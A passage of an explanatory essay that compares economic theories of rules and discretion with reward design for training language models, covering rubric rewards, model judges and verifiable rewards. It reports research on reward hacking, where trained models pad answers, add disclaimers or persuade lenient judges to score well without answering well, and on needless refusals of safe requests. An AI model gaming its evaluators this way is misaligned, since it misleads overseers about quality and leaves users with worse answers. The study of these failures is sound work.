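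AI training doesn't depend on this kind of trust, because the program automatically applies whatever score the evaluator gives. Developers can therefore add a judged score to a checker's score without making either less credible. They still have to choose the weights, and Prendergast and Topel's reason for keeping the weight on judgment low still applies.

### Why rigid organizations look worse than they are

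Comparisons between organizations often make rules look bad. Powell discusses a survey in which the economists Bloom and Van Reenen scored manufacturing firms from 1 to 5 on eighteen management practices, such as how they promote people and whether they keep trying to improve their processes. Firms with higher scores sold more, made more profit, grew faster and were less likely to close. These correlations alone don't show that the low scorers should copy them.

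But Powell's warning about such comparisons applies here, because firms with more internal conflict perform worse and also have more reason to be rigid. In the worked example with one budget, a firm with a disagreement of 2 loses 0.47 more with its door closed than a firm with a disagreement of 1 loses with its door open, but it would lose a further 0.375 if it opened the door.

The argument doesn't prove that rigid firms have chosen well. Powell accepts that some may have adopted bad practices by mistake or because their managers didn't know of better ones, and outsiders could help those firms by changing those practices. A correlation between rigidity and poor performance can't distinguish these firms from the ones that chose well.

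The Indian and Pakistani experiments are less exposed to this problem because the researchers introduced the change themselves instead of comparing organizations that had chosen different practices. Hoffman and colleagues had to rely on managers who decided for themselves how often to overrule the test, which is why much of their paper deals with other explanations. AI developers can avoid the problem more easily by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with a rule and one with a judge, and comparing the results on a reference score.

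### When a rule should do better in training

An evaluator's information matters most in cases where the evaluator disagrees with the rule. Suppose a developer has a model judge and a rule each pick the better output in 1,000 pairs. They disagree on 200 pairs, and a reference evaluator, such as an expert with plenty of time, agrees with the judge on 120 of them and with the rule on 80. The judge then has information that the rule misses. Hoffman and colleagues had trouble making this comparison because a firm rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Developers keep the rejected outputs and can have them scored too. The test is only as accurate as the reference evaluator, and for some tasks nobody has a reliable one.

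Bias requires a separate test, since a well-informed evaluator can still favor the wrong things. Developers can vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the length or friendliness of an answer, and see whether the score changes. They should also repeat the comparison of judge and rule on outputs from late in training. If the reference evaluator now agrees with the judge on only 80 of 200 disagreements, the rule has become the better guide. Prendergast and Topel's model gives a reason to expect the judge to lose its early advantage when its score carries a lot of weight.

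The rule also has to measure the goal. The hiring test did this fairly well because its makers had built it from answers that predicted success in the job. Random inspections did it badly because they ignored which plants were likely to be dirty. For a training rule, developers can ask the reference evaluator how many of the outputs that pass are good. They should repeat this check after training on the rule, because training gives a model something like thousands of attempts at the test with a score after each, which job applicants don't get. A rule that identified good answers before training may afterward identify answers that fit the rule without being good.

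## Evaluator discretion and fixed rubrics

Before replacing a rater's judgment with a rule, a developer needs to know how much the ratings depend on judgment. Written principles settle some comparisons and leave others open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure how often each happens.

### How much written principles leave open

To measure raters' discretion, Buyl and colleagues ask which of two outputs, if either, each principle favors. The principles agree if at least one favors an output and none favors the other, which leaves the rater nothing to decide. They conflict if they favor different outputs. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply to someone with a headache, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favors either output, the principles are indifferent, and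 the rater can choose on any grounds.

The researchers applied this to two public datasets in which people had compared outputs for safety. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which output better fit each principle.

| Dataset | Principles agree | Principles conflict | Principles indifferent | Raters depart from agreeing principles |
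|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 14.4% |

The last column covers only pairs on which the principles agree. Across all pairs, this means raters followed a clear verdict from the principles in about 36% of cases in the first dataset and 33% in the second, and decided the rest on some other basis.

Buyl and colleagues call the departures arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and Anthropic, which collected HH-RLHF, largely let its raters use their own intuitions about harm. "Agreement" can also mean that one principle favored an output while the other twenty favored neither, and a rater who preferred the other output may have had a good reason outside the 21 principles. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's judgments on single principles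 also involve some discretion. The figures are better evidence of how much these principles leave unexplained than of how careless the raters were.

Indifferent pairs, where no principle favors either output, matter most for influence activity because a rater who has to pick a winner may pick the output that contains a compliment. Adding principles would reduce indifference, but Buyl and colleagues expect it to create more conflicts between principles. Making principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs to which no principle applies.

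### From constitutions to rule-based rewards

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares outputs using a written list of principles. Anthropic reports that the model used one principle for each comparison. The model therefore didn't have to weigh two principles against each other in any single comparison, and the balance between them depended on which ones were used.

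Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. They had found a similar problem with human raters. When users wrote about self-harm, some raters preferred answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help anyone in another country.

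They broke the desired behavior into small statements that are either true or false of an output, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". Rules then rank the combinations. If the model should refuse a request, a brief apology with a refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an output with the forbidden content ranks last. During training, a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the program adds a weighted sum to the ordinary reward model's score:

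total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability)

The researchers generated outputs of known rank and fitted the weights so that better outputs got a higher total, rather than choosing the weights by hand. People had to label only 518 outputs, which the researchers used to tune the grading prompts.

For comparison, they trained another model on safety ratings from experienced raters, who scored outputs from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. Researchers on the team then judged the models' outputs without knowing which model had produced each one.

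| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules avoided most of the needless refusals that came with the human ratings, but let through some disallowed content. The combined score weights both errors equally, so a developer who worries mainly about dangerous requests might prefer the human ratings. Rule-based rewards beat training without any safety data by only 1.3 points on that score.

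The human ratings contained too few examples of refusals that deserved a low score, and the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before the final comparison, but the problem suggests that some of the gap came from which examples the raters had scored rather than how much discretion they had.

### How a rubric scores an answer

Rule-based rewards apply the same rules to a whole category of requests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate rubric for each prompt, which allows much more specific criteria, such as the correct dose for a particular patient. Separate rubrics also extend training with explicit criteria to open-ended questions that no program can check, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

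In their method, a language model first reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers assign these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A model judge then decides whether an output meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$r = \dfrac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$

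Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with a long rubric doesn't count for more than one with a short rubric. Pitfalls are worded positively, so an output earns those points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a user takes the blood thinner warfarin, has a sore back, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A flattering answer might be: "What a sensible question! You clearly look after your health. Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding, so try it for a few days and see how you feel." A plain answer might be: "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees, because together they can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer. Get urgent care for black stools or bleeding that won't stop."

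A hurried rater who enjoys the friendly tone might give the flattering answer 8 out of 10 and the plain one 7. A rubric could score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting that the user try it and see | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
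| Names a safer painkiller | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that regular paracetamol can also affect warfarin | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | **4.6** | **1.0/4.6 = 0.22** | **4.3/4.6 = 0.93** |

The compliments add no points because no criterion mentions them. The reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues shows the effect on training. If $\beta = 2$ and the two answers start out equally likely, the overall ratings, rescaled to 0.8 and 0.7, make the flattering answer 1.2 times as likely as the plain one. The rubric makes the plain answer about 4.2 times as likely as the flattering one.

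A fixed rubric also differs from evaluator discretion when two answers meet the same criteria. Both get the same score, so training does not favor either.

### What rubrics gained over an overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
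|---|---|
| An overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| An overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The full gain over a plain rating is 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric produces nearly 8 of them. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than less discretion. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors models trained on them. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over a plain rating was at most 7%.

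The rubric results in the table come from a version in which the judge reads all the criteria and then gives one rating from 1 to 10, rather than from the formula. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, which they call brittle. A judge can decide that one dangerous sentence outweighs four good ones, even if the fixed weights would produce a high score. But a pleasant tone can also affect the judge's single rating, whereas it would affect the formula's score only if it changed the verdict on some criterion.

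### Where the discretion goes

A rubric shifts many decisions from the rater to whoever writes it. If the warfarin rubric also listed "acknowledges the user's concern" as an important criterion, the flattering answer's score would rise to 0.32 and the plain answer's would fall to 0.81. Some users may want that criterion, but it would also reward the model for some of what the rubric had stopped rewarding.

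Rubric writers also make mistakes. One question in the training data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric made explaining immulcifiers an important criterion, so an answer that only pointed out the error would lose those points. The reference answer was a single sentence about boric acid, so the model had to work out most of the seven criteria from the question. A mistake in a rubric affects every output scored with it, whereas a careless rater might make the same mistake only once.

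The weights determine which criterion takes priority when an answer can't meet them all, but they may matter less than they seem to. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights, which lets whoever ranks the example outputs set these priorities.

The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If the flattering answer added "you could always mention it to your doctor", a lenient judge might accept this as advice not to take ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement, which would double the score to 0.43.

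*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters by training copies of one small model with the same rubrics and five different judges. HealthBench scores ran from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about as large as the gain from training with the least effective judge. However, these judges gave one rating for the whole rubric, and separate verdicts on each criterion might have narrowed the range.

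A single judge can be very consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge graded the same output on the same criterion three times, and all three verdicts matched in 96% of cases. But a judge that is always lenient would also give matching verdicts.

Some criteria leave evaluators less discretion than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for criteria that ask for a list or for depth. Clearer wording might reduce this disagreement, and Han and Kim (2026) tried it in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five judges apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies, then had a language model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most.

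On the summaries, agreement among the judges then rose by 0.069 from 0.577, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the method had found the right places to edit. But the judges agreed no more with the human experts than before, and on the other two datasets neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting had apparently led the judges to share a reading of the clauses that was not the experts' reading. Han and Kim also used a model to look for criteria simple enough for a program to check, and it found none among 75.

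Another option is to leave contested outputs out of training. When Liu and colleagues averaged two judges' ratings, the trained model scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by training on each judge alone. When they also ignored the roughly 5% of outputs on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. This avoids training on doubtful ratings, but it doesn't filter out answers that both judges overrate for the same reason.

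### Whether deciding in advance helps

Some critics doubt that rules can remove discretion. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that a general principle doesn't determine what to do in a particular case. Somebody has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle, and what to do when it conflicts with another. Adding more rules doesn't remove the need for these decisions. A developer could add a rule about whether "mention it to your doctor" counts as advice against ibuprofen, but if the next answer contained "check with a pharmacist" instead, a judge would have to interpret the new rule too.

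Razeghi is right that discretion remains, but for influence activity it matters when somebody exercises it. As with the Christmas rota, deciding in advance helps because whoever writes a fixed rubric chooses the criteria and weights before the model produces the outputs, so no answer can influence what earns points. An answer can still sway the judge, but if the program adds up separate verdicts, swaying the judge on one criterion in the warfarin rubric gains at most 0.22, and on the optional one only 0.07. With an overall rating, persuasion could affect the whole score.

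This defense holds only while the criteria stay fixed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes newer methods that update the rubric during training, using the model's own outputs and failures. These updates can fix a bad criterion, but if high-scoring outputs tend to be warm as well as accurate, an update may add warmth as a criterion. A habit shared by thousands of answers would then have changed the rubric, even though no single answer was written to influence it.

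Razeghi still relies on principles but recommends recording why one prevailed over another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision. Separate verdicts on each rubric criterion provide part of this record. A developer can see which five criteria the flattering answer failed to get its score of 0.22, and can dispute any of those verdicts, whereas a rating of 8 out of 10 comes with no reasons.

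Reviewing the evaluator's decisions doesn't show whether the trained model has learned them. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models rank the 21 principles when the principles conflict. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models they trained put 14% and 21% of principle pairs in the opposite order from the human raters. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before training. The researchers got these rankings by asking each model to choose between two existing outputs. Razeghi points out that a model's choices between prepared answers may differ from what it writes itself, so developers also need to check the trained model's own answers.

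## How models satisfy a rubric without answering well

A fixed rubric stops compliments from earning points, but a model can still score well without answering well. An answer may persuade the judge that it meets a criterion when it doesn't. Or it may meet every listed criterion but be bad in ways the rubric doesn't cover. The economics of incentive pay gives a reason to expect training to find answers of this second kind.

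### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be better for the reason the critics give, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

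One of their proofs concerns a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The proof has three premises:

- The builder can move attention freely between speed and care, and only the total amount is tiring.
- The builder will do some work for a fixed fee, without any bonus.
- Care is essential, so a job done without it is worth nothing to the owner.

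Under these assumptions, any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to focus only on speed and makes the job worthless, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee.

The first premise holds only partly for a trained model, because a model doesn't divide limited working hours among tasks. Some qualities of an answer do compete, since an answer that covers more points is usually less concise. Others may improve together. For example, a model that learns to explain one drug interaction may get better at explaining interactions that no criterion mentions. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also compares linked qualities of an AI system's output to tasks that compete for a worker's effort or make each other easier.

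The second premise holds in a modified form. A model starts with habits from earlier training, and these can persist without reward until new training rewards different behavior. But a developer can't copy the fixed fee, because giving every output the same score teaches the model nothing. The closest equivalent is to stop training. Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. In medical advice, accuracy is essential, and no list of facts can cover every false statement an answer might contain.

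*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI and points out that the performance measure there is transparent. This gives developers one advantage over the homeowner. They can read every criterion and weight, so they can check what the rubric rewards before training begins.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In each field, a weak judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) graded one copy's answers during training, and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) graded another's. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied a reference score. On the starting model's answers, the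 weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits were worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejected 4 points' worth, the share would be 40%.

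| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. On HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, the medical model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits with the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

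Training also widened the gap between the judges. The weak judge gave two to four times as many wrong credits as the strong one on the starting model's answers, and about seven times as many during training. The comparison is rough because the two counts define a wrong credit slightly differently, but it supports the earlier warning that a judge can be accurate enough for ordinary outputs and still too inaccurate to train on.

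The panel makes mistakes too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be credits that the panel wrongly rejected.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three types. Applied to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, they might look like this:

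| Type of failure | Share | What the criterion asks for | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | A safer painkiller and its maximum dose | The painkiller without the dose |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | A warning about serious bleeding | "Be careful with ibuprofen" |
| A related point counts as the right one | 29.4% | Advice against taking ibuprofen | A general discussion of painkillers and blood thinners |

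These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, though the strong judge made fewer mistakes. Vague or incomplete text can satisfy the rubric if the judge fills in the rest. None of the three types of mistake involves flattery.

### When a correctly applied rubric favors a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with its starting version. When the panel's models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the starting version on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

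| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The gap is probably due in part to the instructions for judging without the rubric, which told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller gap, but the lower rating for factual correctness would still be a concern.

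One possible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, gained the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

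Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims, and therefore more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. So the answers seem to have become less accurate mostly because they got longer. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they didn't train on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

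A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead, so presence criteria are easier to write. They can also be easy to satisfy. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes flawed criteria that check for keywords, headings or length. An answer can pass a keyword check by mentioning a term, even if what it says about the term is wrong.

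### Buying back a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to how a rubric's points are combined. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics whose points are added together, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on case-specific criteria much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

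Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer did not advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

When a rubric is scored by adding up points, each criterion is worth a fixed number of points. One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earned 10 points, while stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user had just said, earned 8. A model that leaves out the warning signs can therefore recover most of those points by restating what the user said about the accident.

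The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to measure how much each edit changed the score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless rewording changed it.

Their repair sorts the criteria into two to five groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

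$R = \dfrac{\sum_k W_k S_k}{\sum_k W_k}$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $S_k$ is 1 if the answer meets all the criteria in the group and 0 otherwise.

The earlier warfarin rubric has three criteria about ibuprofen (total weight 2.9) and three about safer painkillers and warning signs (total weight 1.7). A short answer that advises against ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk meets only the first three, so it scores 2.9/4.6, or 0.63. A long answer that meets every criterion except the advice against ibuprofen scores 3.6/4.6, or 0.78. If each set of three forms a group, the short answer still scores 0.63, but the long one loses all credit for the ibuprofen group and drops to 1.7/4.6, or 0.37.

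In the full method, a language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's points. The table compares this method with several alternatives.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
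| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, critical criteria weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, but the judge gives one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, but the model still did much worse than before training. One reason is that points still add up across groups. In the car accident rubric, the group about recognizing an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails only that group still scores 75%.

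The researchers' own results cast doubt on their claim that the medical criteria are not to blame. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, helped nearly as much as grouping. This fits the view of Mahmoud and colleagues that the rubrics leave out important faults. Combining the new criterion with the rewritten groups raised appropriateness to 43.1, so both explanations are probably partly right. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

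One overall score did as well as the rewritten groups, so giving the judge back some discretion fixed some of the problems caused by a rigid sum. But a pleasant tone can again affect the whole score, as it can with the overall ratings that Gunjal and colleagues used.

A simpler method, training the model to imitate good example answers, did better still on medical advice. Appropriateness reached 66.3, with about the same coverage as the rewritten groups. A rubric had helped select those examples, so using a rubric seems to have done less harm in choosing among finished answers than in steering a long training run. However, imitation hurt performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on a science test for an eight-billion-parameter model.

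The size of the problem also depends on the judge and the task. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, instead of 28.1, when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. In creative and practical writing, training on added points improved appropriateness, and judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

### Which problem a rubric reduces

A developer can tell whether an answer persuaded the judge or exploited the rubric by having a stronger judge grade the same answer with the same rubric. If the score drops, the original judge gave credit too easily. If the score holds but good evaluators without the rubric prefer a different answer, the answer is exploiting the rubric.

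A rubric mainly reduces persuasion, because the judge scores each item separately and a mistake on one item can add only that item's points. It does much less to stop models from exploiting the scoring rule, and can make that worse by offering a fixed number of points for easy items. Only persuasion is influence activity in the strict sense. If a judge correctly credits a useless disclaimer, the answer hasn't swayed anyone, and the fault lies with whoever decided to reward disclaimers.

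A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes about whether an answer meets a criterion, but it still applies bad criteria. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Reducing the remaining loss requires changing the rubric or how its points are combined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers another option, which is to leave out criteria at random during training so that each one is a less reliable source of points.

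Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training score did not indicate this peak.

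### Repairing the rubric

Developers can add negative criteria, which take points away for specific faults. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to create these criteria during training. A language model looks for common flaws in the higher-scoring answers that make them worse for the reader, such as padding, stock openings or a repeated template. It then writes a criterion against each flaw.

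If a penalty is simply added to the total score, an answer can earn the points back on other criteria. Employers face a similar problem when they choose between limiting personal phone calls and banning them, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that bans are popular partly because they are easier to enforce. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use the equivalent of a ban by giving a total score of zero to any answer that breaks an anti-exploitation criterion. In their tests, this worked better than averaging the penalties with the other criteria. But a ban also makes mistakes more harmful, since one badly written criterion can reduce a good answer's score to zero.

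Li and colleagues write these bans during training. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote beforehand. If the model's answer met a criterion only by exploiting it, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban. Otherwise, the judge identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion.

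In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The model returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script rather than a programming script.

The researchers tracked how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With continual revision of the rubric, the rate was still rising when training ended after 300 steps, and had reached 47%.

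Revising the rubric brings back the risk that a habit shared by many answers will shape it. The reference answer helps because it doesn't change as the model changes. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had the reference, but only 67.1% when it didn't. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against the risk differently, by preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require while revising and reweighting criteria in response to the model's errors.

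This method may be limited for the most advanced models, because it needs a good reference and no stronger model exists to write one. Putting the rubric in the prompt might partly make up for this. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt, compared with 0.25 when it wasn't. However, a model given the rubric may also write a reference that exploits it.

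Developers can also look for ways to exploit a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that earns full marks. Another confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric. They accept the revision only if the bad answer then loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. They repeat this for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision added the missing check.

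Yang and colleagues tested whether the rubrics could identify the known better answer in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer checklists don't explain the gain. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing out bad answers. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

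Because the attacks happen before training, the criteria can stay fixed during it. But seven rounds of attack cover far fewer possibilities than a training run, so training may find a loophole that the attacker missed. The repairs also depend on the model that confirms the faults, and that model may mistake a harmless feature for a serious fault.

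## Rewards that a program can check

An answer's wording can still affect whether a judge applying a rubric decides that it meets each criterion. Training with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks something specific, such as whether the final number is right. The program returns a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes this as a way to eliminate the subjectivity of human preferences, since a fixed program always gives the same output the same score.

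A checker has no discretion when it scores an answer. The score stays the same whether the model calls its answer certain, compliments the user or explains itself well. In the extension of Powell's model where influence costs nothing, no weight above zero helps, and a checker gives zero weight to the model's remarks about its own answer.

Training on this score makes correct answers more likely. But a flattering correct answer gets the same score as a plain one, so training doesn't make either more likely relative to the other. A model that already flatters people may well keep doing it.

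### One training step

Suppose the problem is: "A coat costs $84 after a 30% discount. What was the original price?" The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The model writes eight outputs, and a program compares the answer in each box with the stored answer, 120.

| Output | How many | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 in the box, with sound working | 2 | 1 | +0.625 |
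| 120 in the box, with faulty working | 1 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 109.20 in the box, stated with great confidence | 4 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 120 in the text, but no box | 1 | 0 | −0.375 |

Three of the eight outputs pass, so the average is 0.375. The training algorithm makes the outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely. This comparison within a group is the core of a popular algorithm called GRPO, which, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, does without the separate network that an older algorithm used to estimate how well an output should score. The model's overall objective is

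average reward − (penalty weight × distance from the starting point)

so the familiar penalty for drifting away from the original model still applies. A smaller penalty weight corresponds to a larger $\beta$ in the reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues.

The table also shows two mistakes by the checker. It rewards the output that reached 120 through faulty reasoning, and gives no reward to the one that worked out the price but left out the box.

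For code, the checker runs the program. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the tests are that [1, 2, 3] should give 2 and [9, 4, 7] should give 7. A program that sorts the list and takes the second number from the end passes both tests and scores 1. A comment in the code claiming that it handles repeated numbers has no effect on the score. The claim is false, since the program returns 5 instead of 3 for [5, 5, 3], but the score doesn't reflect this because no test includes a repeated number.

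### From Tülu 3 to current practice

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Others had already done this for mathematics alone. *Tulu 3* extended it to instructions that a program can check and made it a stage of a general training pipeline, after preference training.

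In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek went further. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers trained a first model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic with only two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". The developers gave up a more flexible evaluator because the model would learn to exploit it, which is close to Milgrom and Roberts's reason for rules.

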